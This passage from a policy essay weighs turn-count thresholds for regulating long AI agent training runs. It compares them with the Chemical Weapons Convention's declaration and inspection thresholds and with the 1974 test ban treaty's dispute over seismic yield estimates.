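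The Chemical Weapons Convention uses numbers in all three ways. The one-tonne threshold for thiodiglycol requires only a declaration. The ten-tonne threshold makes the site subject to inspections, which can last up to 96 hours and normally happen at most twice a year. Inspectors compare the records with the declaration and check that the site isn't making undeclared chemicals that are more dangerous.

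A regulator could copy this by requiring a report above 20 turns and a review above 200. The calculator assistant and the search agent would need a report, the coding agent would need both, and the maths run would need neither. Wrongly including the calculator assistant would then mean only some paperwork for its developer. Under ARI's proposal, no developer would face a penalty merely for a truthful disclosure, and the same protection here would give developers less reason to split tasks or redefine turns. But reporting alone wouldn't stop anyone from training a dangerous agent.

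Reviewing flagged runs costs a regulator more than applying a numerical rule. In the earlier made-up example, a horizon threshold flagged 305 of 1,000 training runs, 297 of them harmless. If each review took one inspector two weeks, the regulator would need about 13 inspectors working for a year. But a reviewer can ask what a scoring model predicts or test a developer's rebuttal, and a numerical rule can't. A ban based on the same threshold would stop all 297 harmless runs.

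The convention's central ban depends on a chemical's purpose, not on a fixed weight. The OPCW, which oversees the convention, says on its website that a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its intended purpose is permitted and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Quantity therefore serves as evidence of purpose. A company that makes 50 kg of thiodiglycol for mustard gas breaks the rules, even though that amount is far below the declaration threshold.

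According to the OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals*, no country may hold more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals, or produce more than one tonne of them a year. These chemicals have few or no peaceful uses, so a low limit does little harm to ordinary industry. Long training episodes are more like thiodiglycol because they have many ordinary uses, such as teaching a model to repair software.

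The thresholds also vary widely with the danger of the chemical. Declarations start at 1 kg a year for BZ, an incapacitating agent, and at 30 tonnes for phosgene, a former weapon that industry uses to make plastics. A single turn limit for all AI training would ignore such differences in danger, so a regulator could set a lower limit for agents whose tools can change things outside the sandbox.

### The dispute over 150 kilotons

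Nuclear testing shows what can go wrong when a ban depends on a disputed measurement. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons. Each country estimated the yield of the other's explosions from their seismic waves. American scientists had worked out the relation between waves and yield largely from tests in Nevada, where hot rock absorbs much of the waves' energy. The colder rock under the main Soviet test site carried the waves better, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same yield.

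Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, concluded that failing to allow properly for such differences had led to false claims of Soviet cheating. Even without that bias, the estimates were rough. In the 1980s, people often put the uncertainty at a factor of two, so an estimate of 200 kilotons was compatible with a true yield anywhere from 100 to 400 kilotons.

The countries testing the weapons couldn't predict the yields exactly either. In *Threshold Test Ban Treaty Oral Understanding*, the US national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, wrote in 1976 that the two sides would not treat one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as violations, but that either could ask for consultations about them. He told the American ambassador not to commit to any figure for the size of a permissible breach.

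A limit on AI training might need a similar allowance if it used the 95th percentile of episode lengths, which a developer can't predict because episode lengths change as the model learns. A developer would have little excuse for exceeding a turn cap, because it can enforce one exactly.

The two countries narrowed the dispute by measuring explosions together. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says these joint experiments led to the treaty's ratification in December 1990, 16 years after it was signed. The National Academies say close cooperation gave the countries a shared understanding of how seismic magnitude relates to yield.

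AI developers and inspectors could do something similar before any limit took effect, by each counting the turns and tool calls in the same sample of saved attempts and comparing their totals. This would show whether they were applying the definitions in the same way, but not which definition to use. An explosion has one true yield, even if nobody can measure it exactly, but correct counts of the turns in the software repair could range from 2 to 65, depending on the definition.
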